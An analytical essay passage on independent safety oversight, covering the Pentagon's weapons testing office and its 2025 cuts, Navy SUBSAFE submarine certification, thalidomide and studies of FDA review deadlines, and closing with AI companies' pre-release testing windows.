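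The contractors, laboratories and Pentagon organisations developing a weapon run their own developmental tests to see how the design is progressing. Operational tests come later, usually before the Pentagon commits to full production. In these, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use the weapon as they would in combat, against realistic threats. The main operational test uses equipment built to the production standard.

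In 2015 the Navy tested a system that protects the CH-53E helicopter from heat-seeking missiles. Crews sometimes had to restart the system to clear a fault, and the manual correctly listed how long each step took. Only a realistic test showed that the steps together could leave a crew at risk for an extended time during a mission.

Most of the office's work is judging whether weapons do their job, which is a broader question than whether they are safe. It judges whether a system is effective, whether troops can keep it running and use it safely, and whether it would survive an attack. Effectiveness and safety overlap in war, since a gun that jams endangers the person holding it.

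### What the office can stop

Each armed service has its own agency that runs operational tests. DOT&E monitors the tests and writes a separate evaluation for the defense secretary and Congress. A programme on its oversight list cannot legally start an operational test until DOT&E approves the test plan. The office can also refuse to approve the master plan that a programme needs for its major reviews.

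The testing office seldom rejects a plan. In *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted the testing office's decisions for fiscal years 2010 to 2014. The testing office approved 245 master plans and 375 test plans, and disapproved 14 documents. One of the 14 was an old version that the programme had submitted by mistake.

The office can delay a test, and with it a programme's next review, but it cannot stop a weapon. Bertrand, in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, reported that it has no enforcement mechanism and no legal power to shut a programme down. Senior officials can buy a weapon despite a damning evaluation. Congress provided for independent evaluation but did not give the evaluator stop authority over the weapon itself.

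### Whether testing makes weapons slow

Programme managers have understandable reasons to resent operational tests. Most of the cost comes out of their programmes' budgets, and it comes late, when development money is running out and the weapon may already be in production. A bad result can then mean altering equipment the Pentagon has already bought.

An independent assessment that the Pentagon's head of acquisition commissioned in 2011 found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, costs or delays. The testing office reviewed 78 programmes that year and estimated that operational testing added about 1 percent to the average programme's total cost.

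For its 2015 study, GAO asked acquisition and test officials in the services which programmes had had significant disputes with the office. They named 42 of the 454 that the office had overseen in those five years. GAO then studied ten of the most serious cases. It found that the office had valid concerns in all ten, and that seven of the disputes had only limited effects on cost or schedule.

The other three disputes were expensive or threatened a real delay. For a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer, the office wanted the Navy to put the radar and combat system on an unmanned ship and fire missiles at it, because a close-range test would endanger a crew. The Navy preferred to combine more limited tests with simulation. The unmanned ship would have added $320 million to $470 million, according to preliminary estimates, although the office thought the Navy could recover about $230 million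 by reusing the equipment. The second dispute began when the office found that the Pentagon lacked the means to test the F-35 fighter against current electronic threats. Resolving it also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The third concerned the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. The office wanted the Navy to set off an explosive charge underwater near the ship to see what would break. The Navy agreed in 2007, but decided in 2011 to test the next carrier instead. Testing the *Ford* could delay its deployment by one to six months. Waiting for the next ship would delay the findings by five to seven years, while shipyards went on building carriers to the same design.

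The services had every reason to report their grievances to GAO, so they probably left out few large ones, but they judged for themselves which were "significant". Service officials also complained that final approval could take a long time, and that junior staff at the office sometimes agreed to a plan that their superiors then rejected, so the evaluator did create some bureaucratic friction. GAO's study is good evidence that the office rarely caused a large delay by insisting on a test, but it covered disputes and did not measure the ordinary time spent preparing and running tests.

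Many weapons are already late when they reach the operational testers. In 2015 the Air Force expected the new control system for its GPS satellites to begin operating in 2022 instead of 2018, and blamed the delay on severe problems with software development.

Involving testers earlier could save time. A December 2025 GAO report, cited in the letter from Senator Warren's office, found that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely left out this practice. By August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of the report's 13 recommendations.

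### Faults that everyone already knew about

*Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a chapter of the office's annual report for fiscal 2014, covers 48 programmes that had operational tests that year. Fifteen had no significant problems. Four of those 15, including the Reaper drone and a guided artillery shell, had postponed their tests to fix faults, and the later tests checked whether the fixes had worked.

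The other 33 programmes had problems serious enough to harm the office's evaluation of them. The tests turned up 27 new problems, 11 of which could not have been found in earlier testing, but also 42 that people had known about before the test began. In the later stages of testing, nine programmes had known problems with effectiveness, and five of the nine had no identified fix for at least one of them.

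In fiscal 2015, DOT&E counted tests instead of programmes, so the two years are not directly comparable. It found significant problems in 48 of 75 tests, and 29 tests revealed problems that nobody had known about. Most of the problems were again already known. The office also checked on the 33 programmes that had done badly the year before.

| Position a year later | Programmes |
|---|---|
| All fixes made and confirmed in an operational test | 3 |
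| Some or all fixes made, but tests showed new or known problems | 20 |
| Some fixes possibly made, with tests under way or planned | 6 |
| No fixes planned, or no plan to test them within two years | 4 |

A year is a short time to repair a warship or a missile defence system, and some programmes had scheduled their fixes for a later upgrade. The office also has an interest in showing that its tests find faults. Even so, the figures suggest that finding faults was often easier than fixing them. In the formula from the first section, *d* was fairly high for these weapons and *a* was lower.

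Realistic tests sometimes improved *a* as well. Contractors had already seen faults in a system that defends Navy ships against cruise missiles, but nobody gave the repairs high priority. Then an operational test showed that the faults could cause a ship to miss incoming missiles, and correcting them became more urgent.

### F-35s that could not fight

The Pentagon sometimes accepts a weapon that everyone involved knows is not ready. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the F-35 programme gave new jets an upgrade called TR-3, which included new main computers and cockpit displays. The hardware and software performed so poorly in developmental tests that the programme delayed deliveries and put finished jets into storage.

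Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, then agreed with the armed services and the programme office to resume deliveries with a reduced version of the software, which disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025 the US services had received 158 jets with the upgrade, out of 812 F-35s in all. None of the 158 was capable of combat. The programme had developed two versions of the software for use in the field and classed both as unsuitable for operational testing.

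Accepting the jets had some advantages, since pilots could train in them and engineers could update the software later. The people who made the decision also knew about the faults, unlike the senior NASA managers who approved the *Challenger* launch. But the case shows how little influence an independent evaluation has once the buyers have decided to accept the product.

The software for older F-35s also had problems. The programme had planned three versions of one update and needed at least thirteen. In February 2024 the operational testers halted their own tests because of critical faults and instability, and they resumed only limited testing that October. During fiscal 2025 they filed 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. The update had by then spent more than 45 months in flight testing without reaching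 the squadrons, compared with 13 months for each of the two before it. The office attributes the delays partly to unstable software and partly to the demands of developing and testing the TR-3 upgrade.

### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate any work that was redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* reported a smaller cut, from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, probably because it counted people rather than authorised posts. By January 2026, the number of civilian posts had risen to 45.

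Hegseth said the change would save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. A Pentagon spokesman told Bertrand it would remove duplication and return the office to the role Congress intended. In a speech that November, Hegseth made a broader case for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops waiting for a new weapon have to fight with the old one, which may be more dangerous than a new one with some faults. For example, the Nimrod crew died in an aircraft that should already have been replaced.

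A former senior defense official told Defense One that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe. The services run the tests, write the first evaluations, and have their own large testing organisation. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards. Another former official, from the first Trump administration, doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law required.

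The first official's argument assumes that the services judge their own weapons candidly. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, objects that military testers ultimately answer to service leaders, who have reasons to want weapons in the field quickly. The safety staff at NASA's field centres were in a similar position.

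The motive for the cuts is also in dispute. Bertrand reported that in late April the office had put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, on its oversight list. Senator Jack Reed said that the cuts appeared to be retaliation for some of the office's recent oversight decisions. The Pentagon denied that the cuts were connected with Golden Dome.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) examined the first year after the order. The oversight list had fallen from 265 programmes to 173. This drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO they each had more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. Military Times (2026) reported particular gaps in electronic warfare.

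The order also disrupted the testers' work. They lost access to their test data for about two months when the contract with the research institute that managed it stopped. They also lost some of the secure rooms they used for classified programmes. More junior staff replaced the office's senior deputies, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services. The replacements may find it harder to press an unwelcome finding.

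The office oversaw few of the weapons that the Pentagon was developing fastest. The Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes, and its staff feared that the military services would use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The cuts may not be the main reason for the limited oversight, since the law does not explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them.

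Early fielding also leaves evaluators with less data. In 10 of the 28 system evaluations the office published in fiscal 2025, it did not have enough data for a full assessment. It could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36 percent) effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. However, 11 systems are too few to establish a trend.

GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Military Times pointed out that GAO did not identify a case in which this had happened. One year without an identified case is too short to be reassuring, since the shuttle flew safely for years after NASA began cutting its safety checks. Much of GAO's evidence came from the remaining staff, who had reason to dislike the cuts, but the lost posts and the interruption in data are documented.

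### Twenty-five years of reports

On July 30, 2026, the office took down the public links to the past 25 years of its annual reports, all of which were unclassified. Reading them through official channels now requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for military staff and certain government employees and contractors.

The Pentagon said it removed the files because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences. The concern is reasonable in principle, because a collection can reveal more than any single item in it. But the office already withheld sensitive details. Its 2015 chapter, for example, says only that one torpedo has "several other classified problems". The removal also did little to keep the files from a foreign intelligence service. POGO found on August 17 that they were still available on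 the Pentagon's website to anyone who had the addresses, and it has published its own copies.

The legal objection to the removal rests on two statutes. One requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report with no distribution controls. The other requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. POGO says the removal appears to break federal law. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision by August 26.

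The Pentagon had kept the annual report off its public website before, though reporters and the public could still get a printed copy. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online so that people could hold weapons programmes to account.

Publication matters more for this office than for a regulator that can ground an aircraft, because the office relies on persuading others. Congress uses its findings to decide what to fund. If journalists and outside experts cannot read the findings, officials can ignore them with less political risk. The same problem arises with secret tests of AI models.

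### Testing weapons that use AI

In December 2024 the office produced the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The reorganisation five months later closed the directorate whose work included emerging technologies, although the office set up new units for cyber and space.

In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E said testers need expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also said cyber test teams need to know more about attacks and defences that use machine learning. The office planned to study the effects of recent staff reductions on the Pentagon's whole testing workforce, including gaps in its knowledge of new technology.

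The report recommends simulated test ranges where developers can run an autonomous system's real hardware and software in combat-like conditions. It also recommends using data from a system's whole life, from the contractor's first tests to its use by troops, which would suit software that keeps changing after the main operational test. The office also wants testers to measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who operate any kind of military system, and considers this more important as the systems depend more on complex software and AI.

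Simulation could make testing faster and let testers try situations too dangerous or expensive to stage. It is useful only if it matches reality, so the office wants testers to compare simulated results with physical tests. In fiscal 2025 the office rejected one test plan and one master plan because neither provided enough resources to check the simulations.

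## Submarine certification and drug review as evidence in favour of slow process

The US Navy does not let a submarine operate without restrictions until several offices agree that it is watertight, and no company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. These reviewers can refuse approval, whereas the Pentagon's testing office can report that a weapon is unfit for combat but cannot keep it out of service. Submarine certification and drug review both involve a lot of paperwork, and they offer the best evidence so far that a slow, rule-bound process can save lives.

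### The sinking of USS *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear-powered submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Nobody knows exactly what happened, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction:

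1. At least one pipe joint fails, and seawater floods the engine room.
2. The crew cannot reach the equipment that would stop the flooding.
3. Salt spray causes short circuits. The reactor shuts down, and the submarine loses propulsion.
4. The crew tries to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air freezes and blocks the pipes. The submarine is now too heavy to rise.

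*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors examined 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique. They worked on a "not-to-delay vessel basis", so they could test only as many joints as the schedule allowed. Fourteen percent of the joints they tested were substandard. If the rest were in similar condition, *Thresher* had more than 400 bad joints. The test had worked and revealed a serious hazard, but the submarine went to sea with most of its joints unexamined.

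The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and in June 1963 it set up the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, each submarine kept its limits on depth and manoeuvring until it passed an independent recertification. The fleet could therefore keep sailing at depths where there was less pressure on the joints while the Navy gathered evidence.

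### What SUBSAFE covers

SUBSAFE exists to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will keep water out and can recover if it floods. It does not cover whether the submarine can carry out its mission, and other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy marks a boundary on its diagrams around every structure, system and part that matters for keeping water out or getting back to the surface, and SUBSAFE's rules apply inside that boundary.

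Inside the certification boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction and testing. It accepts only "objective quality evidence", which means records people make as they work, such as weld forms, pressure-test results and inspection readings. The worker signs to certify that the job met the requirements. Sullivan told Congress that if the record is missing, the Navy cannot certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done."

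A SUBSAFE record describes one particular weld or valve, and the person who signs it has just worked on it. False entries are still possible, but they are easier to trace. The engineers behind the Nimrod safety case worked from old design documents and never learned that the insulation had gaps. This difference partly answers critics of safety clutter, who might distrust a rule that rejects even a perfect weld if its form is missing.

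When somebody later opens a certified system for repairs, the Navy also requires everyone who authorises, carries out or certifies the work to sign a record that lists the work and the standards it must meet. Boeing's factory needed a record of this kind when workers removed the door panel from the Alaska Airlines plane. Certification can lapse through age, so the Navy schedules inspections of critical parts throughout a submarine's life and checks that nobody has missed one.

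Auditors then check the records against the submarine. In a certification audit, they examine a sample of the evidence for one vessel and inspect some of the installed equipment. In a functional audit, they visit an organisation that does SUBSAFE work, review its procedures and watch people work. They audit private shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters.

### Who can stop a certification

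Three separate groups at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, take part in each certification.

| Group | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Programme managers | Cost, schedule and performance, as well as compliance with SUBSAFE |
| Technical authority | Setting the technical requirements and deciding on any exceptions |
| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Running SUBSAFE and auditing everyone who does the work |

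The programme manager collects the evidence and presents it to a senior official. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. Any of the three can halt the process over an unresolved problem, and the official must discuss dissenting opinions before approving the submarine for sea trials. After the trials, the Navy holds another review before it lifts the remaining restrictions. Many of the designers and senior managers also go to sea on those trials, which gives them a personal reason to be careful.

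A programme manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a requirement. Only the technical authority can, and it must identify the risk and judge it acceptable. At NASA, by contrast, the manager responsible for getting the shuttle's boosters ready also waived the launch constraint on them.

### Losses before and after 1963

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. Between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, wrote that this was still true after 50 years.

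The Navy counts *Scorpion* separately because it had no SUBSAFE certification and because, according to Sullivan, the evidence indicates that the programme would not have prevented its loss. That is fair when judging whether certification works, but less fair when judging whether setting up SUBSAFE made the Navy's submarines safer. Five years after the programme began, *Scorpion* was still at sea without certification, so its crew did not yet have whatever protection the process offered.

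The comparison with the years before 1963 also somewhat overstates the programme's effect. Only three of the sixteen losses came after the Second World War, in 1949, 1958 and 1963, so the rate had already fallen to about one every six years. If the Navy had kept losing submarines at the 1915 to 1963 rate, it would have lost about 13 in the following 40 years. At the post-war rate it would have lost six or seven. It lost one, which is still far fewer, but submarine design and crew training also changed, among other things, and the Navy did not set aside a comparison group of submarines outside SUBSAFE. Most of the people who testify to the programme's success are admirals who ran it.

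The Navy's experience in the 1980s is perhaps better evidence than the count of losses. In 1984 the command ordered a review of the whole programme, and in 1985 it made the safety office independent. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed or had other problems. A group of senior engineers then visited the sites where submarines were built and repaired. They found complacency "fostered by past success" and people treating firm standards as goals. NASA's managers had drifted in much the same way, and the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 made the Navy's review more urgent. The Navy noticed its own drift without losing a submarine first, though nobody can say whether a sinking would have followed had the drift continued. The episode shows that SUBSAFE gave the Navy auditors who could detect normalization of deviance, even though the programme did not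 make people immune to it.

### Why the *Columbia* investigators looked to the Navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organisations that had largely avoided accidents, including SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors. Naval Reactors is the joint Navy and Energy Department programme responsible for the reactors on American warships. NASA had begun exchanging safety practices with the Navy in August 2002, six months before it lost *Columbia*.

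The board admired SUBSAFE's few waivers and its independent checks on programme managers. NASA also had clear written requirements, but its managers could waive them more easily. The board proposed a separate technical authority for NASA, modelled partly on the Navy's.

Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management must critically examine the proposal itself. Contractors must submit formal written recommendations reviewed by other experts, not just slide presentations. The programme records why it adopted each technical requirement, so that engineers who want to change one decades later can find out what it was for. Its director serves for at least eight years, and is therefore more likely to face the consequences of a slowly developing problem than a NASA manager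 under pressure to launch, who could expect to move on before it caused trouble.

The reactor record is impressive, but it measures only reactor safety. *Thresher* had no reactor accident, yet its reactor's shutdown left the submarine without propulsion when it most needed to climb.

The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre that checks rockets for the Air Force and certifies in writing that each is ready for launch. It has its own laboratories and analysts, whereas NASA's safety staff had to rely on the shuttle programme's figures. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches the corporation had checked, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The checks probably explain part of the gap, but the two groups of launches may also have used different rockets, some of them newer and less proven.

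The board may have been too generous in describing SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure. Two months later, Sullivan told Congress that the command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that continued cuts made him doubt whether it could keep supervising submarine construction and maintenance adequately. An independent office can keep all its formal powers and still run short of people with the necessary technical knowledge.

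### Thalidomide

SUBSAFE grew out of a disaster, whereas the most famous success of American drug regulation came before most people knew there was a danger. The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it as a sedative. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, although, according to Global Health NOW, nobody had studied its use in pregnancy. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day.

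The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 for approval to sell thalidomide. The FDA assigned the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes Kelsey as recalling that her supervisors gave it to her because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. According to the FDA, the drug was already available in dozens of countries.

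The law favoured the company. If the FDA did not respond within 60 days, the drug went on sale automatically. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Kelsey remembered at least one drug going on sale this way. To reject thalidomide as dangerous, she would have had to prove that it was unsafe, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, and she had no data to prove it. The shuttle's booster engineers faced the same burden of proof in 1986. But Kelsey could reject the application as inadequate, and she did, because it contained too few reports from physicians and most of those were testimonials instead of proper studies.

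The company had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses. One of its executives, Joseph Murray, pressed Kelsey with phone calls, letters and visits, as UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts. Kelsey kept asking for more testing and for clinical data instead of anecdotes. In December 1960 a medical journal published reports that some users had painful nerve inflammation. Kelsey learned of such side effects while reviewing the medical literature during the delay, and she postponed her decision again.

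In 1961 researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application. More than 2,500 babies in Germany had such defects, compared with 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

The historian Warsh (2018) stresses that Kelsey, as she herself pointed out, belonged to a team that was applying new professional standards to drug applications, although people often tell the story as one woman against a corporation. The team's role makes the case more useful as evidence about organisations, because an agency can train a team and adopt standards but cannot count on hiring someone exceptional.

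Kelsey also had some luck. Her early objections concerned thin evidence and then nerve damage, and doctors abroad discovered the birth defects. The delay worked partly because the drug was already in use in other countries, where it harmed children. This gives some support to the view that even pointless delay can help, since somebody elsewhere may find the danger in the meantime. But a merely slow office would have been disastrous in 1960, because thalidomide would have gone on sale if Kelsey had not acted on the file within 60 days.

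### Deadlines in exchange for fees

In the late 1950s the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months. Reviews then slowed as the agency added steps in response to thalidomide and other failures (Harvard Gazette, 2008). By 1991 the average review took 33 months. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections.

Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. For priority drugs, those that offered a significant improvement or treated a condition with no satisfactory alternative, it was six months. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell behind. By 2001 the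 average review had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The law let researchers test whether drugs approved shortly before a deadline caused more problems than others. Most approval systems have no good measure of whether a decision was sound, but problems with a drug can show up after approval. The FDA may add a "black box", its most prominent safety warning, to the label, or the drug may leave the market.

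### The 2008 study and its correction

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published such a comparison with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They found that 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline later received a new black-box warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of other drugs.

The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for the years 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records were also missing "a whole bunch".

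The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from nearly five to about three. The percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few misclassified drugs could change the result considerably, which is a good reason to trust its direction more than its size.

In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, a spike that did not exist before the law. By the eighth month the rate had dropped almost twelvefold.

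The researchers then took 337 drugs from the deadline era and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, and how many drugs for that disease already existed. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

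These figures do not mean that longer reviews are safer. A drug approved in the tenth month of a ten-month review has been under review for longer than one approved in the fourth. The paper tentatively attributes the damage to the end of the review, when reviewers still have to settle the label and the risk-management plan and give both too little attention because the deadline is close.

Another explanation is that easy decisions come early, so the drugs still under review in the final weeks may be the worrying ones, which would cause more problems under any timetable. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by also comparing the late approvals with drugs that the FDA had approved at a similar stage before deadlines existed, and found similar results. This is some evidence against this explanation, though medicine and the reporting of side effects had both changed between the two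 periods.

### The FDA's objections and later studies

The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors. When they cleaned the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The agency had an interest in this result, since the deadlines brought in about half of its budget for reviewing new drugs, and Carpenter had a reputation to defend. Because there are so few withdrawals and warnings to count, reasonable choices about how to classify a drug can probably make the link appear or disappear.

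*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), raises a different doubt about slow review. Drugs that already carried a boxed warning at approval, or that had priority status, were more likely to have serious problems later, but other easily measured information in the application generally did not predict them. Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers may be unable to see many of these dangers in the data they have. If so, an extra three months with the same file would not help, and the remedy would be larger trials or closer monitoring after approval. However, the study could test only factors that are easy to quantify, so it could not account for how hurriedly reviewers read the safety tables.

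*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) supports the deadline effect. It followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, about a third of which had a safety event after approval. Drugs approved near a deadline had such events at 1.9 times the rate of others, with a plausible range of 1.19 to 3.05. This effect is smaller than Carpenter's, and the study is only a partly independent check because it covers some of the same drugs.

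The same study found that drugs the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others. Speed surely did not make them safer. Reviewers could probably decide quickly because the evidence was clear. But the result makes it harder to defend judging a review by its length.

### Approvals before the holidays

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators rushed drug approvals even where no law set a deadline. In data from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 18.6 percent of all drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere.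 The FDA's budget year ends in September, so an official annual target would not explain a rush in December. Cohen, Gurun and Li think regulators are trying to finish pending work before these dates.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The study found no sign that the December drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to arrive in the rush. The American estimate is statistically weak in the study's most demanding model, while the European one is stronger. The reports record suspected effects, and popular drugs attract more reports, although controlling for sales in the American data did not change the result.

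Cohen and colleagues used these reports to roughly estimate deaths from rushed reviews. Regulators in the United States and Europe approve 77 drugs in an average December, and drugs approved at other times have about 1,200 reports each. An extra 20 percent for the December drugs comes to around 18,500 reports. If 7.6 percent of those involve a death, as in the American data, rushed reviews cause about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000. All of these estimates depend on the drug having caused each reported death, which is often uncertain.

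Their explanation for why the rush produces approvals rather than rejections applies well beyond medicine. Companies and patients see an approval at once and welcome it, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. Nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented, so the reviewer gets no credit for preventing it. Cohen and colleagues suggest holding drugs approved in busy periods for a second look in January, a delay of a few weeks at the point where mistakes seem most likely.

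### Patients who wait

Delaying a good drug can also kill people. When average review times fell from 33 months to 19, patients got new medicines about 14 months sooner. If a hypothetical heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a 14-month delay would lead to almost 1,200 deaths. Doctors would record the cause as heart disease, so no database would list them as deaths from delay.

Patients understood this, and organised groups of them were among the law's intended beneficiaries. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines could still do more good than harm if they speed up decisions enough. Cohen and colleagues similarly concede that the December rush might help patients on balance if regulators are generally too cautious. They could not observe the benefits that people got from the drugs, so their estimate of lives lost does not account for them.

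How much harm a delay does depends on what people have in the meantime. Americans who could not buy thalidomide had other sleeping pills. A patient with an untreatable cancer has nothing else to take, which is why priority drugs get a shorter review deadline. The Navy had a milder version of this problem and eased it by letting uncertified submarines sail at limited depth. Regulators can sometimes do something similar by approving a drug only for the patients with the most to gain.

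### What submarine certification and drug review have in common

In both processes, reviewers know in advance what question they must answer. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy checks whether a submarine will keep water out and can surface if it doesn't. The FDA asks whether a drug, at a particular dose, is safe and effective for a particular disease. Reviewers can disagree about the answer, but they know what would count as one. Nobody at Boeing or the FAA had to answer an equally plain question about MCAS as a whole. A narrow question can also miss a risk, as the makers of thalidomide missed the risk in pregnancy, and it is much easier to write after an accident has shown what to ask. That is a serious obstacle for AI, where researchers do not yet agree on how to test whether a model is concealing its aims.

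Submarine certification and drug review also place the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. A submarine with a missing weld record stays restricted even if nobody has shown that the weld is bad. American drug law in 1960 worked only partly this way, because an application was approved automatically if the regulator did not object, so Kelsey had to rely on the application's weaknesses to withhold approval.

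The reviewers also use their power to refuse approval. The FDA approves only about 60 percent of the applications it receives, whereas the Pentagon's testing office seldom rejects even a test plan. A company that expects a real chance of refusal has a reason to run good trials before it applies. The deadline studies suggest that this power can weaken without any change in the law, when a reviewer knows that a late decision will cost the agency money and that a bad one will not be discovered for years.

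Most of the slowness in drug development comes before the FDA's review, which takes months. Human trials typically last five to ten years and involve thousands of patients, and about 90 percent of the drugs that enter them never reach the market. Drug companies spend years on testing because they cannot sell a drug without the results. People who hope a bureaucratic AI project would be safer reverse this order by assuming that delay will lead to testing.

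## Pauses, test windows and safety reviews at AI companies

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how long to test a new model and which results would make them hold it back. In 2026 OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training for safety reasons, and outside evaluators reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models were safe enough. The record is short, but it gives some idea of what developers do with extra time.

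### How long outside evaluators get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to look for dangers in new models, down from months. One person who had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, recalled that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. It reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to stay more protective than the rival.

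Periods for outside testing can still be short. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to judge the model's alignment. It tested the model on five tasks through an API, which lets programmers send requests to a model and receive its answers. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

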